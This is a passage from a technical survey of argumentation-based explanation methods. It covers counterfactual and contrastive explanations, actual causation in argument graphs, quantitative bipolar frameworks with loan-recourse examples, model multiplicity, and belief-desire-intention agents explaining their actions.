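Fish with red wine gets one penalty, for the fish. Pasta with red wine also gets one, and fish with white wine gets three, so the solver returns the two menus with red wine. For a semifactual, step 3 requires the goal to keep its label, and step 4 penalises each argument that keeps its label instead of each argument whose label changes.

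The last step uses asprin, a system that lets answer-set solvers handle preferences. Alfano and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds all the right labellings and no others. They report no running times, but hope to benefit from the efficient solvers entered in ICCMA, a competition for argumentation software. The translation is easy to adapt. For example, adding a rule that forbids fish would leave the vegetarian with only the pasta.

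### Necessary, sufficient and contrastive explanations

Borg and Bex explain why an argument is in without changing the graph or choosing another labelling. On their definition, an argument is *necessary* for accepting braking if it is relevant to braking and belongs to every admissible set that contains B. A set of relevant arguments is *sufficient* if its members don't attack each other and the set defends both itself and B against all attacks. (These are not the necessary and sufficient reasons of Amgoud and Cooper, which concern changes to the features of a case.)

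In the original car graph, the only admissible set that contains B is {E, C, B}, so C and E are both necessary, and {C, E} is the only sufficient set. C alone is not sufficient because it does not defend itself against D. C and E are also the arguments whose rejection by Sakama's edit makes the car swerve, so the two methods give the same result here.

To explain why an argument is *not* accepted, Borg and Bex delete another argument from the graph and check whether the rejected one becomes acceptable. Deleting either C or E puts S in, so each is necessary for the rejection of swerving. Deleting an argument gives the others the same labels as Sakama's first edit does, because an argument that is out has no effect on the others' labels.

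For contrastive questions, Borg and Bex compare the reasons for two verdicts. The answer to "why brake *given* that the car did not swerve?" is the reasons that the two verdicts share. The answer to "why brake *despite* not swerving?" is the reasons for braking that are left after removing those for not swerving. In the car's graph, both verdicts have the same reasons, C and E (the motorcyclist and the second sensor). These are the "given" answer, and the "despite" answer is empty because every reason for braking is also a reason for not swerving.

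Unlike a search for the closest labelling, this method works even when the graph has only one labelling, because it explains what the car did. Borg and Bex also allow comparisons between two extensions. For example, when the sensors share a power supply, the extension in which the car brakes can be compared with the one in which it swerves. The person asking has to choose which extensions to compare, and could use Alfano and colleagues' distance to find the most similar extension with a different decision.

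The methods can disagree about the same argument. In the graph with the icy lane, which has the same structure as one of Borg and Bex's examples, the passenger might ask how much the motorcyclist mattered:

- On Borg and Bex's definition, the motorcyclist is sufficient but not necessary, because {I, B} is an admissible set without C.
- With Sakama's edit, rejecting C leaves one preferred labelling in which the lane is icy and the car brakes, and another in which the lane is gritted and the car swerves. Without the motorcyclist, the car might have swerved.
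- With Alfano and colleagues' method, there is no counterfactual, because the car brakes in every labelling of the unchanged graph.

All three answers are correct, but the edit is the most useful to the passenger. If she heard only that the motorcyclist was not necessary, she could conclude that the car would have braked anyway, which is true only if the car would have accepted that the lane was icy. Hearing that there is no counterfactual could mislead her further, because she might think that nothing would have made the car swerve. But a single edit can also mislead her when rejecting one argument allows another to take over its role.

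## What if no single argument was decisive?

Suppose the self-driving car has a third sensor, which also confirms the motorcyclist. This adds an argument F to the car's original graph (F no longer stands for the mechanic's test). Like the second sensor's confirmation, E, it attacks the doubt about the first reading, D:

$$E \to D, \qquad F \to D, \qquad D \to C \to S \to B$$

E and F are both in, so D is out, the motorcyclist's presence (C) is in, swerving (S) is out, and the car brakes (B). If the explainer rejects only one of E and F, no other label changes, because the other still defeats D.

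Changing one argument and checking the outcome is a but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. C passes, so the passenger still hears about the motorcyclist. Neither sensor's confirmation passes, even though the car would have swerved into the motorcyclist if both had been missing. An engineer relying on the test could conclude that the second and third sensors were each useless.

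When no single argument was decisive, the outcome is overdetermined. *Modelling Cause-in-Fact in Legal Cases through Defeasible Argumentation* (Pisano, Prakken and colleagues, 2025) defines overdetermination as different causal paths leading independently to the same effect. It matters in law because courts have to decide who caused a harm, and if two people each did enough to cause it, a but-for test would clear them both.

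### When a backup would have taken over

In *preemption*, one path to an outcome blocks another that would have led to it. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of six arguments that have no content, but the graph could describe another drive:

- α: A motorcyclist is on the left.
- β: The taxi behind is signalling left.
- ω: The taxi is staying in its lane.
- ε: The taxi is moving into the left lane.
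- γ: The car should swerve.
- η: The car should brake.

α attacks γ, and also ε, because the taxi can't move over while the motorcyclist is there. β attacks ω, ω attacks ε, ε attacks γ, and γ attacks η.

| | α | β | ω | ε | γ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual labels | in | in | out | out | out | in |
| α rejected | out | in | out | in | out | in |
| α rejected, ε held out | out | in | out | out | in | out |

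Without the motorcyclist, the taxi would have moved over and the car would have braked anyway, so α fails the but-for test, as does β. But only the motorcyclist actually kept the car out of the left lane, since the taxi never got there.

The last row shows how to tell them apart. The explainer rejects α but holds ε at its actual label, "out", so that the taxi can't take over. The car then swerves, which makes α a cause. No similar change makes β a cause, because α is enough to keep γ out.

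*Argumentation and Causal Models in Human-Machine Interaction* (Munro, Bloch and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle. But Billy's stone didn't actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw.

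### From attacks to equations

Liu and colleagues' idea of holding some facts fixed comes from a definition of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The definition starts from a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how they depend on each other. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a forest fire. Lightning (L), a dropped match (MD) and the fire (FF) each have the value 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, such as L = 0, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

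The labelling rules give each argument's equation, which determines its label from the labels of its attackers. A solution is a labelling that satisfies all the equations, so the solutions before any intervention are exactly the complete labellings. Munro and colleagues had already translated argument graphs into equations, but they used only two labels and covered only graphs without cycles.

To test a suspected cause, the explainer starts with ψ, which states the actual labels of one or more arguments. It changes at least one of these labels, which gives ψ′. It may also hold other arguments, called *witnesses*, at their actual labels, χ. The argument to be explained can't be a witness. Then ψ is an *actual cause* of η being in if it meets three conditions:

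- **Actuality:** ψ is true in the actual labelling, and η is in.
- **Counterfactual condition:** for some ψ′ and some choice of witnesses (possibly none), the intervention leaves η out or undecided. In symbols, $\mathcal{M} \models_{\exists} [\psi' \wedge \chi]\, \neg\mathbf{in}(\eta)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of equations, the square brackets contain the intervention, and ∃ means that one solution is enough.
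- **Minimality:** no smaller part of ψ meets the other two conditions.

Every but-for cause is also an actual cause, because it meets the counterfactual condition without any witnesses.

In the graph with three sensors, E is not a cause by itself under any witness, because holding F at its actual label keeps D out. But rejecting E and F together puts D in and B out. Since F isn't a cause alone either, the pair is minimal and is an actual cause.

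Borg and Bex's definition of a necessary argument also picks out the motorcyclist in the taxi example, since every admissible set that contains η contains α. It excludes both sensors, because each can replace the other. A search for the closest alternative labelling returns nothing in either case, as with the car's original graph.

Liu and colleagues prove that their own method always returns something useful if the argument to be explained has an attacker, attacks nothing itself, and is in under some complete labelling. There is then an actual cause that consists entirely of other accepted arguments. (Without the word "other" this would be trivial, because every accepted argument is an actual cause of its own acceptance.)

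Their proof picks one attacker of the argument and rejects all the accepted arguments that attack it. The proof has a gap because another argument may then take their place, as the taxi does. Holding the attacker's remaining attackers at their actual labels closes the gap, so the result still holds. The but-for test has no such guarantee. If the left lane had been icy as well as occupied, and nobody disputed either fact, neither the ice nor the motorcyclist would pass the test.

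### What a joint cause means

The statement that two things are jointly a cause is easy to misread. In Halpern's forest example, lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and a fire starts. If the wood was wet, both were needed, so each is a cause by itself and minimality rules out the pair. If the wood was dry, either was enough, and only the pair is a cause. But in ordinary English, "the lightning and the match together caused the fire" suggests that both were needed.

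It would be clearer to tell the engineer that either sensor's confirmation was enough, and that the car would have swerved only if both confirmations had been missing. This gets harder with more sensors, because if ten had confirmed the motorcyclist, the joint cause would have ten members.

The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed, avoids joint causes of this kind. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions. E's confirmation and F's were each enough to defeat D, so each is a cause by itself. Pisano and colleagues build their account of legal causation on this test.

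In *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System*, Munro, Sarmiento and colleagues (2023) also use NESS. They prefer it to interventions partly because interventions take a lot of computation and, according to critics, make causal enquiry subjective.

Their version has its own problem, which shows up in a conversation about how to examine a baby. A radiologist suggests an MRI scan in two days. The doctor objects that the disease wouldn't show up on an MRI, and the radiologist replies that it would. Much later, the doctor says the case is an emergency, which rules out waiting. The method counts the doctor's early objection as a cause of the final rejection, even though the radiologist had answered it, apparently because the suggestion had to be rejected and then accepted again before the emergency could defeat it. If the doctor mentions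 the emergency first, the objection is no longer a cause.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

Any witnesses that make the test succeed will do, and Liu and colleagues leave the question of what kind of witness this takes to future work. The lack of restrictions can produce strange causes. Suppose the car's radar restarted a minute ago. The restart is a reason to doubt the radar's readings, but it also triggered a self-test, which the radar passed and which removes the doubt. The graph is

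$$R \to N \to T \to V, \qquad R \to M \to P \to T$$

where R is the restart, N is the claim that the radar has run without a break, M is the claim that it has had no self-test, P is the passed test, T is the doubt, and V is the radar's reading.

V is in with or without the restart. But if the explainer rejects R and holds N out, the doubt remains and there is no self-test to remove it, so V is out. The restart is therefore an actual cause of the car's accepting the reading. This seems wrong, because the restart only raised a doubt and then removed it.

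Witnesses can also describe a drive that would not have happened. In the taxi example, the intervention that makes α a cause describes a street without a motorcyclist, where the taxi signals left with nothing in its way but doesn't move over. This is a reasonable way to find out what the decision depended on, but a poor way to answer the passenger's question, "what would have made you swerve?" If the explainer names only the motorcyclist, she will wrongly think that the car would have swerved without the motorcyclist.

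The right answer is that the car would have swerved if the motorcyclist had not been there and the taxi had not been signalling. Rejecting both α and β puts η out. But the pair is not an actual cause, because α is one by itself, so an explainer that returns only actual causes never gives this answer. Liu and colleagues call their actual causes counterfactual explanations, but those causes are better suited to the contrastive question of why the car braked instead of swerving.

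The taxi example doesn't strictly need a witness. Liu and colleagues limit the but-for test to switching an argument between in and out, as Sakama's edits do, but their definition of an actual cause also allows a change to undecided. If α is undecided, then so are ε, γ and η, which is enough to make α a cause. This answer is right, but the reason for it is doubtful, because the car would brake whether α was in or out, so uncertainty about α shouldn't make braking uncertain. The labelling rules don't account for this because each argument's label depends only on the labels of its attackers.

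### Arguments built from a causal model

*Argumentation-based Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Bengel, Blümel and colleagues, 2022) had earlier built arguments from a causal model of the world, whereas Liu and colleagues treat a graph of arguments as a causal model.

In their medical example, coronavirus causes covid, the influenza virus causes flu, and either illness causes fever. Covid also causes shortness of breath in patients who are at risk of it. The system assumes that a patient has neither virus unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a patient has a fever, would they still have had it if a vaccine had prevented covid? Pearl's procedure for answering has three steps:

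1. Find the background facts that fit the evidence. Giving up as few assumptions as possible, the patient has either coronavirus or influenza.
2. Change the model so that the patient doesn't have covid.
3. Work out what follows. With coronavirus, the patient would have had no fever. With influenza, they would still have had one.

The vaccine therefore might have prevented the fever. If the patient is also short of breath, they must have coronavirus, and the system can keep its assumption that they don't have influenza. It then concludes that the vaccine would have prevented the fever.

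Bengel and colleagues do all this in one graph. They copy every variable except the background ones, so that the actual patient and the imagined, vaccinated patient share the same viruses but can have different symptoms. Each argument draws a conclusion from the default assumptions and attacks any argument that assumes the opposite. Three arguments matter for the patient with a fever:

- There is no influenza, so there is coronavirus.
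- There is no coronavirus, so there is influenza.
- There is no coronavirus, so the vaccinated patient has a fever.

The argument for coronavirus attacks the other two, and the argument for influenza attacks it back. This gives two stable extensions, and the vaccinated patient has a fever in only one of them. Bengel and colleagues prove that this method, called a twin network, always gives the same result as the three steps.

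A causal model of the car would also avoid the oddity of a sensor confirming an absent motorcyclist, because the sensor's report would depend on what was in the lane. But someone has to supply the model. Bengel and colleagues also allow only yes-or-no variables, and acknowledge that their method would not handle uncertain causal links well.

Munro, Sarmiento and colleagues (2024), in *An action language-based formalisation of an abstract argumentation framework*, object that this approach resembles a but-for test and so gets overdetermination wrong. If the patient had both viruses, for example, preventing covid alone or flu alone would not have prevented the fever. But these answers are correct for Bengel and colleagues' question about what would have happened, and they mislead only someone who wants to know what caused the fever.

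### When there are several solutions

In a causal model without feedback, every intervention has exactly one solution, but Halpern points out that with feedback there may be several or none. Argument graphs always have at least one complete labelling, so an intervention on them always has a solution but may have several. Liu and colleagues therefore define a weak version of the counterfactual condition, which requires the outcome to be missing from at least one solution, and a strong version, which requires it to be missing from all of them.

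The weak and strong versions can give different causes. In the earlier example of the mechanic who tested the sensors' shared power supply, the car might have swerved or braked without the test. On the weak version, the test is a cause by itself. On the strong version it is not, but the test and the second sensor's confirmation are jointly a cause, because the car would certainly have swerved if both had been missing.

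This is also a counterexample to Liu and colleagues' theorem that every actual cause on the strong version is also one on the weak version. The theorem is true for single arguments, but on the weak version the mechanic's test is a cause by itself, so the pair is not minimal and therefore not an actual cause.

Liu and colleagues use the weak version for their explanations, so a passenger told that the car braked because a mechanic had tested the power supply would not know that it might have braked anyway. Liu and colleagues also suggest adapting the method to stable semantics, which would need care because an intervention could then leave no solution. A claim about all solutions is trivially true when there are none, so almost anything could count as a cause under the strong version.

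### Finding the causes and telling people

Liu and colleagues have not yet written a program to find actual causes or worked out how hard the search is. Trying every possibility would quickly become impractical. In the taxi example, the but-for test takes only five edits, one for each argument besides η. A search for actual causes could leave each of those five arguments alone, hold it as a witness, or change it to either of the other two labels. There are 992 combinations with at least one change, although a good algorithm could skip many of them.

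It would also have to decide what to report. Under Halpern's definition of an explanation, which Munro and colleagues describe, this depends on what the listener already considers possible. An explanation is trivial if it names only facts the listener takes for granted, so a passenger who had seen the motorcyclist would need a different explanation.

Liu and colleagues defend their definition by appealing to intuitions about which arguments are causes, but report no tests with users. Munro and colleagues also left user evaluation of their 2022 translation to future work. Most people would probably agree that the car braked because of the motorcyclist and not the taxi. It is much less clear whether they would understand that two sensors can be a cause together when neither is a cause alone, or whether hearing this would help them judge how much to rely on the car.

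## What if arguments have strengths, or several models disagree?

When two backup sensors both confirm the motorcyclist, losing one doesn't change any labels. But an engineer could reasonably think that two confirmations are better than one. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) can represent this by giving each argument a numerical strength and allowing arguments to support one another as well as attack. The language-model systems described earlier, which rate arguments for and against a claim, use frameworks of this kind.

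### Calculating an argument's strength

Each argument in a QBAF starts with a *base score*, usually between 0 and 1. A rule known as a gradual semantics then works out the argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *CE-QArg*, illustrate their work with a rule called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debates". It first combines the attackers and supporters into a single number:

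$$E = \prod_{\text{attackers } a}(1-\sigma(a)) \;-\; \prod_{\text{supporters } s}(1-\sigma(s))$$

Here σ is final strength, and a product with nothing in it counts as 1. The rule then adjusts the base score τ:

$$\sigma = \begin{cases}\tau + (1-\tau)\,E & \text{if } E > 0\\ \tau - \tau\,|E| & \text{if } E \le 0\end{cases}$$

For example, the argument's strength moves 40% of the way from its base score to 1 if $E$ is 0.4, and 40% of the way to 0 if $E$ is −0.4.

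If an argument has a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.4, then $E$ = (1 − 0.4) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, and the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A system that accepts arguments with a strength of at least 0.6 would accept this one. With one supporter and one attacker, $E$ is the supporter's strength minus the attacker's, and acceptance here requires a difference of at least 0.2. The decision would therefore flip if the attacker were stronger than 0.6 or the supporter weaker than 0.6.

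In the sensor example, suppose the doubt about the first reading has a base score of 0.5 and the two confirmations that attack it each have a strength of 0.9. The doubt then has a strength of 0.005. With only one confirmation it would be 0.05, ten times stronger but still negligible. An explainer can now tell the engineer that the second confirmation made a small difference. However, if one confirmation had a strength of exactly 1, its factor in the product would be 0, and the other would again make no difference.

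### Why did the ranking change?

Often the important question is which of two arguments is stronger. In *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024) explain why an update to a framework changes which one is stronger. Their example uses a simpler rule than DF-QuAD. The rule adds the strengths of an argument's supporters to its base score and subtracts the strengths of its attackers, with no upper or lower limit on the result.

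An agent is deciding whether to buy or sell a commodity. Buying has a base score of 1 and selling has 5. A market condition, *a*, has a base score of 1, supports buying and attacks selling. Buying therefore has a strength of 2 and selling 4, so the agent sells. Then the base score of *a* rises to 2, and a new argument *d* (base score 1) attacks *a* and supports another new argument, *e* (base score 3), which attacks selling. Buying still has a strength of 2, but selling falls to 0, so the agent buys.

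To find out which changes mattered, the explainer can undo some and keep the rest:

| Changes kept | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 4 |
| *a* | 3 | 3 |
| *d* | 1 | 5 |
| *e* | 2 | 1 |
| *a*, *d* | 2 | 4 |
| *a*, *e* | 3 | 0 |
| *d*, *e* | 1 | 1 |
| all | 2 | 0 |

Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón define three kinds of explanation:

- A set of changes is **sufficient** if it alters the ranking when all the other changes are undone. The smallest such sets are {*a*} and {*e*}.
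- It is **counterfactual** if it is sufficient and undoing it, while keeping the other changes, restores the original ranking. {*e*} qualifies, because without it selling leads by 4 to 2. {*a*} does not, because undoing it leaves a tie.
- It is **necessary** if it is a minimal sufficient set that overlaps with every other sufficient set. This is {*a*, *e*}, since the ranking would have stayed the same if neither had changed.

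These results depend on counting a tie as a change of ranking. The change to *a* alone only makes buying tie with selling, so it would not clearly have made the agent buy. Under the paper's informal description, which is stricter, a sufficient set should produce the same ranking as the full update. On that reading, {*e*} is the only minimal sufficient set, and it is also the counterfactual and the necessary explanation. This gives a much simpler answer for someone who wants to know why the agent bought.

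An explainer can also measure how much each argument contributes to a ranking. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) measures contributions to the gap between two arguments, which suits contrastive questions. One of its methods removes an argument and checks how the gap changes. In the original framework, selling leads by 2. Without *a* it would lead by 4, so *a* contributes −2.

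### Looking for a different decision

Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón explain a change that has already happened. A refused loan applicant wants to know about a change that hasn't. Yin, Potyka and Toni look for new base scores that would give a chosen argument, the *topic argument*, a desired strength. In their example, a bank approves a loan if the argument for approval has a strength of at least 0.5 under DF-QuAD:

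| Argument | Role | Base score | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the loan | topic argument | 0.5 | 0.165 |
| High salary | supports approval | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| High risk of layoffs | attacks high salary | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Poor credit score | attacks approval | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Many late payments | supports poor credit score | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Shapley values, from game theory, can explain the refusal by dividing responsibility for it among the arguments. The salary gets 0.0975, the credit score −0.34, the risk of layoffs −0.0525 and the late payments −0.04. (The paper's introduction swaps the last two figures, but its appendix has them right.) These values add up to the fall from 0.5 to 0.165. They identify the credit score as the main problem, but Yin, Potyka and Toni point out that they don't show what would have to change.

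The applicant needs at least two changes. The single change that helps most is reducing the base score of the poor credit argument to zero, but the late payments still give that argument a strength of 0.4, and approval only reaches 0.345.

Yin, Potyka and Toni distinguish three versions of the search. The *strong* version requires the topic argument to have exactly the desired strength, the *approximate* version allows it to overshoot by a small amount, and the *weak* version only requires it to reach or pass the desired strength. A loan applicant only needs the weak version. If the graph has no cycles, all three can be solved trivially by setting the topic argument's base score to the desired strength and every other base score to 0. In the loan example, this means the bank would have approved the loan if it had ignored everything about the applicant.

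To find something more useful, their algorithm, CE-QArg, makes many small changes:

1. It works out which way to move each base score. An argument whose every path to the topic contains an even number of attacks helps the topic, and one whose every path contains an odd number harms it. If an argument has paths of both kinds, the algorithm tries a small change in each round to see what happens.
2. It sets the size of the steps. Arguments that act directly on the topic get a full step, those two links away get half a step, and so on. The topic argument itself gets the largest step.
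3. It changes all the base scores at once, recalculates the strengths, and repeats until the topic reaches the desired strength.

The topic argument's base score reflects how favourable the bank is before it considers the applicant, so the applicant can't change it. With that score held fixed and steps of 0.01, the algorithm takes 41 rounds to get the loan approved. It raises the salary argument from 0.3 to 0.71 and lowers the poor-credit argument from 0.6 to 0.19, the layoffs argument from 0.7 to 0.495 and the late-payments argument from 0.4 to 0.195. These changes add up to 1.23. Lowering only the poor-credit and late-payments arguments, to 0.045 each, would also get the loan approved, with changes that add up to 0.91. Yin, Potyka and Toni don't claim to find the nearest counterfactual, but here the applicant would hear about four changes although two are enough.

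They tested the algorithm on random frameworks with a different rule, called quadratic energy, and allowed an overshoot of 0.1. The algorithm always found a valid counterfactual. On trees of 127 arguments, its changes added up to 4.3 on average, compared with 16.5 for a baseline that tested every argument in every round and used equal steps. It took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 1.5 for the baseline. On graphs with cycles, the baseline found a valid counterfactual only 78% of the time. The largest trees, with 21,845 arguments, took the algorithm 36 seconds.

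The algorithm is fast and reliable, but its results may not be readable. Every argument in these trees has a path to the topic, so the algorithm changes nearly every base score. Few people could use an explanation with over a hundred small changes.

Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, let designers specify which base scores may change. They also search for changes that produce a desired ranking of arguments instead of a particular strength, and show that the earlier strong version is a special case. A bank could use this to exclude changes to its own starting position and to anything the applicant can't affect. With that restriction, there may be no explanation. If only the salary and late-payments arguments can change, the salary argument can reach a strength of at most 0.3, while the poor-credit argument can't fall below 0.6.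 The bank would then have to tell the applicant that no improvement in salary or late payments would have been enough. Their search often succeeds on the layered graphs common in applications, but outside some special cases a failed search doesn't prove that no explanation exists.

### When equally good models disagree

Developers can often train several models that are equally accurate but produce different decisions for the same person. This is called model multiplicity. A counterfactual that is valid for one of these models may fail for another, which matters if the lender later switches models.

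Alfano, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation*, give the example of a bank with three equally good models. All three refuse an applicant who wants to borrow at least £10,000 for no more than ten years:

| Request | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Borrow less than £10,000 | accept | refuse | refuse |
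| Repay over more than ten years | accept | accept | accept |
| Both changes | accept | accept | accept |

An explainer that used only model 1 could suggest that the applicant borrow less, which would fail with the other two models. Repaying over a longer period would work with all three and is an equally small change.

Alfano, Gould and colleagues define four kinds of counterfactual using the logical symbols ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). Each counterfactual must also lie within a set distance of the original case.

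- **∀∀:** all the models made the same decision, and all of them would change it.
- **∀∃:** all the models made the same decision, and at least one would change it.
- **∃∀:** some group of models made the same decision, and all of that group would change it.
- **∃∃:** some group of models made the same decision, and at least one of that group would change it.

A longer repayment period is a counterfactual of every kind, and borrowing less is a counterfactual of every kind except ∀∀. The last two kinds are equivalent because a group can consist of one model. Both require only that at least one model would change its decision.

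The definitions are least informative when the models disagree about the original case, because the first two kinds can't apply. A change that reverses the decision of every model that refused the applicant is then in the same category as one that reverses only one model's decision. To separate such cases, Alfano, Gould and colleagues also count the groups of models that agreed on the original decision and would all change it. Borrowing less has a count of 2 (the empty group and model 1 alone), and repaying over a longer period has a count of 8 (every possible group). The empty group always counts, so a count of 1 means that no model would change its decision. The paper wrongly equates a count of at least 1 with the ∃∀ kind, which requires at least 2.

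A higher count isn't always better for the applicant, because the definitions don't distinguish changes towards approval from changes towards refusal. Suppose models 1 and 2 refuse an applicant and model 3 accepts her. A change that makes model 1 accept her has a count of 2, and so does a change that makes model 3 refuse her. An explainer that gives advice should count only the models that would move towards approval.

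### The same problem with argument graphs

Multiplicity also arises when people build different argument graphs from the same information. In another example from Alfano, Gould and colleagues, three clinicians use the same six past patients to judge whether a new patient is in good health. As in the lending example based on past cases, each case is an argument, but the clinicians disagree about which symptoms and habits matter most. All three graphs classify the new patient as being in poor health.

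The explainer then looks for past cases whose removal would reverse this. Removing case 5 would change the conclusions of clinicians 1 and 3, removing case 2 would change those of clinicians 2 and 3, and removing both would change all three. Alfano, Gould and colleagues present this as a choice between a stronger explanation and one that removes fewer cases.

The result shows which past patients the conclusion depends on, so the clinicians know which records to check. It doesn't justify discarding those records, because removing them doesn't change the new patient's health. Someone already convinced of the answer could also use the method to choose which evidence to discard.

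Alfano, Gould and colleagues also study how hard such explanations are to compute when the question for each graph is whether every argument in a given set is accepted under grounded semantics. A computer can find and check all four kinds in polynomial time. For example, it can get a set that is accepted in every graph by keeping only the arguments in the original set that are accepted in all of the graphs.

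For the counting version, they show that finding a counterfactual is in NP and that checking whether one is the nearest is in co-NP, except at the lowest and highest possible counts. They conclude that finer-grained explanations are harder to compute. This is true, but it doesn't follow from their results, which only set upper limits on the difficulty. To get the desired result in a certain number of graphs with few removals, the computer has to choose which graphs to target. Even if only two arguments prevent that result in each graph, this is as hard as finding a given number of people in a social network who all know each other, a standard NP-complete problem.

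### Choosing which models to keep

A lender could also try to resolve the disagreement instead of describing it. Majority voting gives a single decision, but a counterfactual generated for one model may not change the majority's decision. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) uses argumentation to choose the models and the counterfactuals together.

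One approach treats each model, and each counterfactual computed for a model, as an argument. A model and its own counterfactual support each other. Two models conflict if they disagree about the applicant, and a model conflicts with any counterfactual that fails on it. The accepted arguments are a set of models that agree with one another and counterfactuals that work for all of them.

In the bank's case, suppose model 1's counterfactual is to borrow less, and the counterfactual for models 2 and 3 is to repay over a longer period. Models 2 and 3 conflict with the advice to borrow less, so there are two coherent sets, one with model 1 and its counterfactual and the other with models 2 and 3 and theirs. Choosing the larger set gives the applicant the better advice. But it excludes model 1 only because its counterfactual was poor, even though model 1 made the same decision as the others and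 would also approve the loan with a longer repayment period.

The lender can also rank the models, for example by how fair or simple they are. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) extends the method to four semantics and tests how well it satisfies such preferences and how it scales. Preferences make the choice less arbitrary, but someone has to justify them. An applicant told only the final advice would not know that a different ranking might have led to different advice, or even to a loan.

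### What do the numbers mean?

Telling someone to raise the base score of their salary argument from 0.3 to 0.71 is useless unless they know what salary that would take. If the lender calculates the base score from the salary with a formula, the explainer can convert the new score back into a salary. If an analyst or a language model chose the 0.3, then 0.71 may not correspond to any particular salary.

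It can also be unclear what an argument's strength measures. Lowering the strength of the poor-credit argument from 0.6 to 0.19 could mean that the applicant's credit is better, that the bank is less sure it is poor, or that the bank cares less about it. The applicant might be able to improve their credit and could send evidence to dispute the bank's belief that it is poor, but has no control over how much the bank cares about it.

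Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, separate some of these meanings by giving weights to attacks and supports as well as base scores to arguments. An argument's base score represents how far to believe it, and the weight of its attack or support represents how relevant it is. In their film-recommendation example, the base score for the quality of the acting might come from aggregated reviews, and the weight represents how much a particular user cares about acting.

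A system can learn these weights from a user's ratings and clicks, but according to the paper, they may not match what the user wants. Its method therefore lets users contest a recommendation by asking for a different strength, then searches for weights that produce it. In the example, a user wants a film's score to fall from about 0.83 to 0.3. It is strange to ask someone who just doesn't like the film for a target score. They would probably find it easier to say that they care less about the acting than the system assumed.

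An argument's final strength also depends on the rule used to combine the scores. The quadratic energy rule subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters to get $E$, then uses $E^2/(1+E^2)$ to decide how far to move the base score. With a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.4, this rule gives a final strength of 0.57, while DF-QuAD gives 0.7. If acceptance requires 0.6, the two rules lead to opposite decisions from the same arguments and scores.

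This is another form of model multiplicity, and Alfano, Gould and colleagues suggest extending their definitions to cover it. Suppose the supporter had a strength of only 0.5, so that both rules rejected the argument. Raising that strength to 0.6 would change the decision under DF-QuAD, but only raising it to 0.9 would change the decision under both rules. Recommending 0.9 is safer if nobody can say why one rule is better than the other.

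Researchers don't yet know whether people understand these explanations. Yin, Potyka and Toni left user experiments to future work, and Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón saw no way yet to evaluate their approach in real applications. A comparison such as "the case for buying became stronger than the case for selling" is probably easier to follow than a change from 0.165 to 0.5, but it can still depend on base scores that nobody has justified.

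## How do robots, vehicles and other agents explain their actions, and do people trust them more for it?

A robot or self-driving car chooses one action after another, and each action changes the situation for the next, whereas a lender decides Alice's case once, on facts that stay the same while it decides. An action may therefore make no sense without the goal behind it, as when an agent whose goal is to get coffee starts by fetching a staff card. The reason for an action may also be an earlier step or something another driver was about to do. It is also harder to say what would have happened otherwise, because the agent tried only one course of action.

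Some explainers look up the untried alternatives in a plan that the designers wrote in advance, and others simulate them. Researchers have tested both kinds on people, with mixed results for trust.

### Desires, beliefs and valuings

Winikoff explains the actions of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents with a *goal-plan tree* of their options. Actions are at the tips of the tree and goals at the branching points. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch, in a fixed order or in any order. Others require only one branch, so the agent has to choose.

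In Winikoff's example, the agent can get coffee in three ways. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and the agent must fetch a staff card (its own or a colleague's) before going there. Ann, a colleague, has better coffee that is also free, but the agent can get it only when she is in her office. A shop sells good but expensive coffee.

The explainer gives three types of reason, which earlier research had found that people use when they explain their own choices:

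- A *desire* is a goal above the action in the tree, such as getting kitchen coffee.
- A *belief* is a condition that made the action possible, or one that ruled out another option.
- A *valuing* is a preference for the chosen option over another that was available.

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues had proposed explaining agents in these terms because people tend to think autonomous systems work much like people do.

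Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money for the shop, and a colleague's card is available. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. All six reasons below answer the question "why did you get your own card?" The last two columns show which remain when the question has a foil.

| Reason | Type | "...instead of a colleague's card?" | "...instead of going to the shop?" |
|---|---|---|---|
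| It wanted kitchen coffee | desire | no | yes |
| Its own card was available | belief | yes | yes |
| A staff card was available | belief | no | yes |
| Ann was not in her office | belief | no | yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | valuing | yes | yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | valuing | no | yes |

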